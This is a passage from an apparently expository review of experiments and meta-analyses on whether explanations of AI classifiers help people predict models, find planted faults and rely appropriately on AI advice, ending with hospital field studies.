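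In an experiment with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its estimates. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed the opaque eight-feature model, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates. The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to mislead the model. The model added $350,000 per bathroom however few bedrooms there were, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this estimate than people who could not. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

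Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who had a lot of numbers to read may have overlooked the odd layout. Participants may also have stuck to their own guess at the model's output. Those with an opaque model wrongly expected it to allow for the layout, so they guessed too low. That mistake may have protected them by keeping their own valuations down.

The researchers then had 1,000 people value all the apartments before hearing of the model, and seeing the weights did no harm. In a final experiment with 800 people, nobody had to guess the model's output, but the harm returned, so sticking to a guess can't be the whole explanation. The harm disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It can therefore be avoided, but seeing the weights did not make people better at correcting the model's large errors in any of the four experiments.

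The researchers had used the model's weights to design the trap, since anyone looking for a weakness could see from them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. An expert looking for faults in a transparent model can evidently find them, but the participants were laypeople whose task was to value an apartment.

### Errors that people can and can't learn

In the assembly-line game that Bansal and colleagues built, workers found it easier to learn when to distrust advice from Marvin, the game's AI, if its errors followed a simple pattern. They did worse when the objects had more features, and even a simple pattern could take a while to find. One worker first learned to distrust Marvin's advice on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, and only later worked out that Marvin failed on small circles of any colour.

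Those errors were perfectly regular, but Bansal and colleagues made them partly random in other versions of the game, with 25 workers each. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects in the problem group and never outside it, workers still improved over time, though more randomness made learning harder. When Marvin failed on 85% of the problem group and also on 15% of everything else, workers hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice.

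The payoffs may have contributed to this. At 4 cents for good advice and minus 16 for bad, accepting Marvin's advice outside the problem group was worth on average

$$0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1 \text{ cent}$$

compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed there. Workers who always pressed the "compute" button, which earned nothing, gave up very little, so the experiment doesn't show that people are unable to learn such a pattern when it matters more. Still, Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published in July 2026, takes up the question again because little earlier research had compared different patterns of error.

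Knowing where a system fails can also let people prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had planted failures in an AI player. One failure made the AI stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the participant had an odd number of soldiers. Participants who understood this could prevent the failure by luring the enemy out of that corner.

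An update to the system can make this knowledge out of date, however. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes how a new version can be more accurate overall and still make the team perform worse, if it fails on cases where people had come to trust the system. Developers could also tell people where a system does badly, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes, but they can describe only the weaknesses they have found.

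### Finding a planted fault

To test whether explanations help people find a classifier's hidden fault, researchers usually introduce the fault themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two errors were for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They answered again after seeing the same images with LIME explanations.

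| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated question as a hint. The later experiment by Colin and colleagues, which had separate groups and a similar classifier, makes it more likely that the explanations helped. The fault was also easy to recognize, since anybody can identify snow and knows that it isn't part of a wolf.

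Moreover, the students judged the classifier as a whole. Rejecting it was the right answer, but most of the outputs they saw were correct, and the experiment can't show whether the students could have told which ones to use.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people to choose between two versions of their classifier for atheist and Christian texts, the original and one trained on cleaned-up texts. The original was more accurate on test data (94% against 89%), but the cleaned-up version was more accurate on new web pages (69% against 57%). People recruited online, who saw only the explanations and the texts, were good at picking the version that worked better on new pages. In another experiment, people recruited the same way marked words that the original should ignore, and retraining without those words improved it. They needed to know enough about religion to see which words were irrelevant,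 but did not need to know about machine learning.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people don't know which spurious cue to look for. A spurious cue is a feature, like the snow, that goes with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The researchers planted three: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to an image switched the model's prediction to the associated label more than 85% of the time.

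In their user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. Only some of the participants had been warned about possible spurious cues. One group saw heatmaps, another saw the training images that had most influenced an output, and a third saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept named in advance, such as stripes. The control group saw only the classifier's outputs. The table gives the median ratings.

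| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked without the warning, and that only TCAV worked with it. That is correct if "worked" means that people rejected the faulty model. But even without a warning, the heatmap and TCAV groups rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, so those explanations may have raised some doubt. Showing people the influential training images seems to have made them more cautious about both models.

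Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. In tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps often highlighted a hospital tag on an X-ray even when the model did not rely on it, so a practitioner who sees the tag highlighted can't conclude that the model is faulty. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task, but a high score would not show that people can use the information.

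Professionals can misread explanations too. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) reports on data scientists who used two popular tools to look for common problems in models. One was SHAP, which computes feature attributions, and the other builds models that add up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more. According to Jude's (2020) summary, the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. People can therefore misplace their trust in an explanation as well as in the model it describes.

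## Experiments that ask people to decide with a classifier's advice

A loan officer who can predict a classifier's labels or identify its faults still has to decide what to do with its advice. Many user studies examine that decision directly.

### Confidence scores and shared errors

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. To give participants about as much information as the classifier had, they printed beside each of the eight attributes how many people in ten with that value had the higher income, and gave everyone 20 practice cases with feedback. In each of the 40 test cases, participants answered, saw the classifier's information, and then chose between their own answer and the classifier's. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

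Zhang and colleagues placed nine people in each of eight conditions. The conditions differed in whether participants saw the classifier's confidence score, whether they saw its label or had to hand over the decision without seeing the label, and whether the classifier had access to marital status, its most important input. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%. This gave them many uncertain cases but lowered the classifier's accuracy from 84% on ordinary test data to 75%. People on their own got 65% right.

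Showing people the classifier's confidence scores calibrated their trust. Without the scores, people switched to the classifier's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. With them, people switched much more often when the confidence was above 80%, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared when people delegated to the classifier without seeing its label. But the final answers were no more accurate with the scores.

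Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the cases that were hard for the classifier were also hard for people. When the classifier was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few answers. When it was unsure, their own answers were no better. People were less accurate than the classifier in all five bands, so no rule based on the scores alone, such as following it only above 70%, could have beaten following it every time.

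Shared errors limit what any person and classifier can achieve together. If the final answer has to be one of their two answers, they cannot get a case right when both are wrong. Take an officer who is right about 70 applicants in 100 and a classifier that is right about 80:

| How their errors overlap | Both wrong | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The officer misses every case that the classifier misses | 20 | 80% |
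| The errors are unrelated | 6 | 94% |
| They never miss the same case | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, the classifier alone does as well as any team, however well calibrated the officer's trust is. The income experiment was probably closer to this row than most workplaces are, because the people and the classifier worked from the same attributes and from statistics from the same data. Some participants also knew the person's marital status when the classifier didn't, but this made no difference. The advantage was small, since leaving marital status out had lowered the classifier's accuracy by only one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues expect calibrated trust to help more when the person has knowledge that the classifier lacks.

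Confidence scores may also be of limited help because people misjudge their own accuracy. An officer who sees a score of 80% should follow the classifier only if their own answer is less than 80% likely to be right, and an overconfident officer will often think it is more likely than that. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried three ways of calibrating people's confidence in their own income predictions. Feedback on their calibration worked, and so did asking them to consider the opposite answer, though people found the second method more demanding. When people then worked with AI advice, calibrating their self-confidence improved their performance and made them reject good advice less often, but it did not stop them from accepting bad advice.

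Feature attributions might calibrate trust in a similar way. If a classifier is unsure, the bars for and against its label should nearly cancel out, and people might take that as a warning. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed a chart of these bars with every label. People switched about equally often at every level of confidence, just as they did with no extra information. But each group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

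### When extra trust raises accuracy

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. The researchers picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which meant 84% for the reviews and 65% for the law questions. Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was a short written argument for the law questions and usually a set of LIME highlights for the reviews.

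People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. This happened on all three tasks, but explanations did not increase it. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more willing to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so they became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

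The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people with explanations did about 5% better than people with confidence scores alone. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes made participants more wary.

Two features of the design made it hard for explanations to help. First, Bansal and colleagues took the arguments for right answers to the law questions from a preparation book and wrote the arguments for wrong answers in the same concise style, so people could not tell them apart by how polished they were. Second, people could already tell from the confidence scores where to be careful, because seven of the AI's eight errors in each set of 50 reviews were in the less confident half. When the researchers highlighted evidence for both labels in that half only, people agreed with the AI less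 often there, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, reported a more encouraging result from the hotel-review experiment that Guo, Wu and colleagues later reanalysed. Each condition had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. People alone were right 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while the classifier was right 87% of the time. Highlighting words without showing the classifier's label helped slightly. Showing the label alone raised accuracy to roughly 62%, and adding a statement of the classifier's accuracy raised it to about 75%. Showing the label with highlighted words worked about as well as showing it with that statement.

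The highlights may therefore have made the classifier seem competent. People in this study also followed the classifier more when they saw an accuracy figure, even a poor one. Lai and Tan found that people trusted correct labels somewhat more than wrong ones, but Zhang and colleagues point out that every kind of help in the study increased acceptance of both correct and wrong labels.

When a classifier is this far ahead, accepting its advice indiscriminately works well. Suppose a person with accuracy $h$ and a classifier with accuracy $a$ make unrelated errors on a task with two labels. When they disagree, the probability that the classifier is right is

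$$\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h)+h(1-a)}$$

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Chance that the AI is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% | 87% |
| Incomes | 65% | 75% | 73% | 62% |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | 54% |

The last column is only a rough guide, since errors on the income task were clearly related, but it shows why anything that made people trust the classifier more, even a logo, would have raised accuracy on the hotel reviews. On the beer reviews, switching to the classifier's answer at random was right only slightly more than half the time, so people had to choose which advice to take if they were to improve much.

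### Making people think first

People may choose poorly because reading each explanation takes effort. To address this, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used cognitive forcing, a technique from medicine that interrupts quick judgments with a step such as a checklist or a pause. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and correctly identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in 75% of the meals.

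The researchers tried three forcing designs. Participants answered before they saw the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the advice and explanation at once, and some had no AI. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
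| Right, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy across the meals. Judging by the figures, it lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to about 67% when the AI was right, so some of the improvement on bad advice must have come from following the AI less in general.

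The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over waiting or clicking. Because all the participants with AI help also saw explanations, Buçinca and colleagues can't say whether the designs made people study the explanation or just look harder at the meal. Zhang and colleagues had already made participants answer first, with a ten-second delay before they could submit, and accuracy had not improved. Thinking first is unlikely to help much if the person and the AI are wrong in the same cases.

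Forcing also had drawbacks. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with designs they liked and trusted less. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, this group got both the ingredient and the replacement right 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

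### Making advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who ignore an explanation may be choosing sensibly. If checking the AI's answer takes as much work as solving the problem, an explanation saves them no effort, and they must either solve the problem themselves or accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving.

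They tested this in five experiments with 731 people in all. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line showing the route, and whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the line went through a wall.

On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, people accepted about as many wrong exits with the line as without it. On mazes of 50 by 50, which took much longer to solve, the line reduced overreliance. Written directions for the same route did not help at any size, presumably because people had to trace them through the maze step by step. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw that version accepted a wrong exit, but with so few people, the true rate may not be exactly zero.

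People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each solved maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the mazes in this experiment, so checking its answer could raise the expected payment for a maze by at most 12.5 cents at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one. Many people would reasonably decide that checking wasn't worth the effort at the lower rate.

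Vasconcelos and colleagues think the effort of checking could explain some of the earlier failures. Judging an argument about a law-school question, for instance, takes much of the same reasoning as answering the question. But the maze explanations had a large advantage, because the researchers had made sure that the line crossed a wall whenever the exit was wrong. Anyone who followed the line would find the error. Carla's feature attribution has no comparable sign that a prediction is wrong.

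### The verification argument

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, develop this idea into a general account of when explanations produce complementary performance. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To do better than both the AI and themselves, people have to tell its good advice from its bad advice.
2. An explanation helps them do this only to the extent that it lets them verify the advice, meaning that they can find out whether this particular answer is correct.
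3. Most explanations of classifiers describe how the model arrived at its output, which does not settle whether the output is correct.
4. Many tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.
5. Explanations will therefore rarely produce complementary performance.

In one example from their paper, an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, so the reader can check the answer quickly. But in another, the AI labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, and the reader may miss that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

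Verification can make even a very poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels 80% of images correctly, and an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers are easy to check. If the person accepts the AI's right answers and solves the rest alone, they get

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$$

The first step is hard to dispute, but people can meet its condition without verifying anything. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score did better than either the AI or people working alone. Workers in the assembly-line game could also learn which objects the AI got wrong. Fok and Weld, whose claim is only about what explanations add, accept this and give the example of photographers who override automatic exposure in snow.

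The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Fok and Weld support by listing 29 tasks from earlier studies. On 21 of them, people with explanations did not achieve complementary performance. On three they did, but so did people who saw only recommendations and confidence scores. The other five, one maze task and four question-answering tasks, showed clear complementary performance. According to Fok and Weld, these were also the only tasks in which the explanations allowed verification.

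The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and already knew the results. One of the five successes, a Quiz Bowl trivia study by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had listed what seems to be the same study among those in which the AI would have done better alone. They also noted that the study did not report the AI's exact accuracy.

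The maze experiments suggest that the second step should be about how much effort checking takes. Written directions make it possible to verify an exit, yet they didn't reduce overreliance, and neither did the drawn line on the smaller mazes. Fok and Weld do say that verification comes in degrees and that an explanation has to make it easy enough. That fits the results better, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because anyone can say after a failure that checking was still too hard. A fair test would measure how quickly and accurately people can check the answers before measuring how well they decide. Researchers could test one of Fok and Weld's predictions this way. If people have to say which of three exits is nearest, showing the route to the AI's choice should not help, but showing the shortest route to each exit should.

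The third step has exceptions because an explanation can reveal an obvious flaw without proving the right answer. If a lung-cancer classifier highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt it. Fok and Weld reply that such cases are rare because models often make mistakes for reasons that look plausible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, so the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis. Even a doctor who avoids that mistake has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

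The fourth step is most convincing for forecasts. Two borrowers with identical applications may get the same label, and one may repay while the other defaults. No explanation could have verified both labels in advance. But an explanation can be useful without verifying the label. If it shows that the classifier counted a debt the applicant has since paid off, the officer has a good reason to overrule a refusal, even though the officer still cannot verify that the applicant will repay. Chen and colleagues' account, in which explanations help people who have relevant intuitions about the task, fits this case better.

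If the argument is broadly right, faithfulness matters less than many XAI researchers have assumed, at least for a single decision. An explanation that misrepresents how the AI reached its answer can still help if people can use it to check the answer. A completely faithful explanation, such as a list of all the weights in a large model, may be useless for checking it. Fok and Weld still think faithful explanations can help people find a model's faults and learn over time what it can do.

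### Recent studies of trust ratings

Some newer studies again ask people how much they trust a classifier. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cases people see affect their trust more than what they are told beforehand. They showed 418 people in Britain 15 skin-lesion cases each, with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap for each case. Participants rated their trust in each output and estimated its accuracy. Each participant got one of five sets of cases, which had different mixtures of right and wrong outputs, and one of five introductions. The introductions ranged from no examples to a demonstration that slightly blurring or rotating an image could change the output a lot.

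Ventura and colleagues scored calibration as the distance between people's ratings and various measures of the classifier's performance, most of them calculated from the cases each person saw. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in this distance for trust and 33% for accuracy estimates. The introductions explained about 3% more. The researchers conclude that the cases people encounter matter more than what they hear in advance.

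Part of that difference may come from how they scored calibration. Suppose everyone rated every output at 70%. People who saw a set with 70% correct outputs would look well calibrated and the others would not, even though nobody had noticed any difference between the sets. The set of cases would explain all the variation in calibration scores. In the raw trust ratings, it explained only 6.4% of the variation, and the introductions explained a further 5.4%.

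The study also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, although the statistical models for testing this directly did not give reliable results. Participants did not learn which outputs were correct, so improvement would have been difficult. They also only gave ratings, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed the right advice.

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) tested a global explanation that lets people compare whole classifiers. Of the 196 participants, 100 saw maps of the data for two classifiers of handwritten digits. The maps marked which images each classifier was uncertain about and included some examples. Both classifiers had the same stated accuracy, but people's trust was about half a standard deviation higher for the one with fewer uncertain images. The maps did not make people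 more satisfied or more trusting than plain accuracy figures did.

Newen and colleagues count the preference as evidence of trust calibration. But when they asked people what they had relied on, 36 mentioned the number of certain or uncertain points, and 29 mentioned whether the labels on individual examples made sense. People who rely on the number of points would prefer an overconfident classifier to an equally accurate one that marks more points as uncertain.

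*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) studied whether a language model can make explanation charts easier to understand. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote plain-language accounts of seven charts, including LIME and SHAP charts and a heatmap, and 128 people rated each chart with and without the text. On five-point scales, the text raised people's self-reported understanding of the model by 0.35 points and their trust in its prediction by 0.26. The people who had used such charts least gained the most.

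Truss and colleagues did not test whether people really understood the models better, or whether they could tell right predictions from wrong ones. They also instructed the language model to mention accuracy improvements where it could. The text for a circuit-board heatmap, for example, reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That figure could increase a reader's trust in the prediction without improving their understanding of the heatmap. People in Lai and Tan's experiment similarly followed the classifier more once they saw an accuracy figure.

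## Pooled results and field studies of classifiers

The experiments with classifiers disagree about whether explanations improve decisions, and many had too few participants to settle the question alone. A meta-analysis combines such results into an average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Since experiments differ in their tasks and scoring, researchers first convert each result into a standardized difference:

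$$g = \frac{\text{average score with help} - \text{average score without it}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If loan officers with explanations average 79%, officers without them average 77%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then $g$ is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

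### What explanations add to advice

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, started from 393 articles but could pool only nine. The others did not fit the topic, did not measure accuracy on a classification task with separate groups of participants, or left out necessary statistics. In 33 comparisons with 5,083 participants, people who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.59 standard deviations, but the advice alone could have produced that gain. Only 11 comparisons, with 999 participants, tested the same advice with and without explanations. The difference there was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Standard deviations in these experiments were between about 5 and 12 percentage points, so 0.07 is less than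 one point of accuracy.

The results varied considerably around that average. According to the meta-analysis, the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74. The largest benefit, 1.36, came from an experiment on insulin doses in which only 15 people received explanations. The researchers who ran it had found no significant difference.

Schemmer and colleagues also report that, compared with no help, explained advice helped people much more with texts (0.72) than with tables of data (0.01). But in seven of the eight comparisons with tables, people had to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The eighth, about incomes, showed a gain of 0.78. The contrast may have more to do with the difficulty of forecasting crime than with tables.

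Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled three times as many articles as the 2022 meta-analysis. Across 68 comparisons with 7,706 participants, explanations added 0.09 to the effect of advice alone, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. This gain is statistically significant but amounts to only about one percentage point. The two averages agree, even though some of the advice Haag counted as unexplained came with confidence scores, which the 2022 meta-analysis had counted as explanations.

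Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding many participants from the analysis. The average effect of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

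The type of explanation did not account for the variation either. Feature attributions added 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and these figures did not differ significantly. Haag concludes that the benefit depends on how well an explanation fits the task. That may be right, but when Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 results, most of the variation beyond chance disappeared and the average hardly moved. Although removing outliers always makes the remaining results look more alike, most of these experiments seem compatible with one small effect, rather than with large benefits and harms that cancel out. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) is among the exceptions: people inspecting product images did better with explanations and took no longer.

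### People with AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (effect size 0.23, interval 0.07 to 0.39). Complementary performance therefore occurs in some cases but not on average.

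Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to this shortfall. It was 0.25 in the 142 effects where people saw explanations and 0.21 in the other 228. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give both topics less attention. Their evidence on this point agrees with Haag's but is weaker, because it largely compares different experiments, which also differ in their tasks and participants.

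What mattered much more was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* has examples of both, from tasks with the same design and the same AI accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
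| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another probable factor is that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone much weaker than the AI has to defer to it almost every time just to match it, whereas someone stronger starts from the higher score and gains from every good correction.

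### Decisions and creation

The same meta-analysis is the main source for the idea that people and AI work together better on creation tasks than on decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues classed a task as a decision if people chose from a set of options or gave a number, and as creation if they produced an open response, such as a text. The table shows how people working with AI performed against each baseline.

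| | Effects | Against people alone | Against AI alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 336 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creation | 34 | +0.52 | +1.07 | +0.19 |

The difference between −0.27 and +0.19 is statistically significant, but +0.19 is not significantly different from zero. Its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, and it is based on only 34 effects, 9% of the total.

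Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines insight, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which an AI can do as well or better. Their figures allow a different explanation. In the creation tasks, the combination beat the AI by much more than it beat people, so people were generally the stronger partner, while the AI was generally stronger in the decision tasks. Since combinations did better whenever the person was stronger, the contrast between creation and decision tasks may largely reflect how weak AI still was at creative tasks in those years. Even when the person was stronger, though, working with an AI didn't always improve the result. In one experiment, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the edited versions scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's drafts (4.7) but worse than summaries people wrote unaided (5.8).

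A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and leaves out simple classifiers. AI agents search the literature, extract the results and update the averages as new papers appear. The October 2026 release contains 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 effects, because most of the experiments did not include a test of the AI alone. On creation tasks, people and AI now performed about equally well alone, while on decisions the AI was clearly ahead. The paper links only one feature to better results against the stronger partner, a division of labour in which the person and the AI handle different parts of a task.

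Unlike the 2024 analysis, *AutoAnalysis* found that AI help improved people's performance more, relative to working alone, when the AI gave an explanation. This result is exploratory. The researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments they compared may differ in many ways besides explanation. For example, the systems that gave explanations may have been better systems.

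### What the averages leave out

Almost all these figures measure performance, which can stay the same while reliance changes. Suppose an explanation leads the loan officer to accept four more of the classifier's recommendations, two where only the classifier is right and two where only the officer is right. Accuracy stays at 79%, so a meta-analysis of accuracy would show no effect, although the officer now relies more on the classifier and catches fewer of its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern on two of their three tasks.

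Raees and Papangelis come closer to measuring trust calibration, since all 22 studies in their review scored appropriate reliance. They count positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Interventions with positive effects include cognitive forcing and second opinions. Example-based explanations, feature-based explanations and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect.

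The five negative results do not mean that five remedies backfired, because Raees and Papangelis include conditions such as a difficult task or a poor first impression of the AI, which nobody would introduce to improve reliance. Counting results also gives a small study with a doubtful result the same weight as a large one with a clear result.

Of the 22 studies, 20 tested novices, mostly laypeople or online workers, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. If Chen and colleagues are right that explanations reveal errors only to people with relevant intuitions, the average comes mainly from people who had little chance of benefiting. The meta-analyses don't settle this. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but in 2026 they found that online workers gained less from AI than other people did.

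Seven of the 22 studies also used a simulated AI, whose answers the researchers had written or chosen in advance. This lets researchers control when the AI is wrong, but the mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than a real classifier's. The maze experiments, in which the line crossed a wall whenever the exit was wrong, are an extreme case. The 65 effects from simulated AI in the 2024 meta-analysis averaged −0.15, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.35, which is too wide to show whether simulation changes the results.

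### Classifiers in hospitals

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists used AI tools in their ordinary work to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. The tools often contradicted a radiologist's first judgment without giving reasons, which left the radiologist less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly took the AI's results into account in their final judgments. They put effort into working out how the results related to their own knowledge, while radiologists in the other two departments did not.

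Laboratory experiments usually present an explanation beside the advice and measure its effect. These radiologists were given no explanation, and those who used the advice had to look for possible reasons for it themselves. The study can't show whether the other two departments were wrong to ignore their tools, because each department had a different tool for a different task, and ignoring a poor tool is appropriate reliance.

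Interviews with clinicians who used a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggest that trust can also develop without explanations. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians came to trust the system through experience with it, endorsement by experts and evidence that it had been validated, even without a deep understanding of machine learning. They saw it as a partner rather than a substitute for their own judgment. An endorsement or a validation study can calibrate clinicians' trust in a system overall, but they can't tell from it which patients the system is wrong about. Experience might help them recognize those cases if the errors follow a pattern they can learn.

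Another hospital tool, Sepsis Watch, fits the laboratory procedure even less well. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how nurses monitored its output and passed their assessment on to emergency physicians, who were therefore responding to a nurse's judgment as well as the model's output. To reduce mental effort, the designers also replaced the continuous risk score with three coloured categories (low, medium and high). Experiments on confidence scores depend on people seeing much finer differences.

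These results do not rule out that professionals would use a good explanation. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that clinicians trust predictions of a patient's decline more when they find the system understandable and accurate. But Hase and Bansal's participants showed that feeling one understands a model is not the same as being able to predict what it will do.

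Field studies can rarely separate the effect of an explanation from other differences between workplaces, such as the tool, the time pressure and the views of senior colleagues. People who agree to talk about a system may also be those who found it useful. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* notes that users of most such systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts. These low response rates might reflect too little trust or a sensible reaction to false alarms, depending on how many alerts were right.

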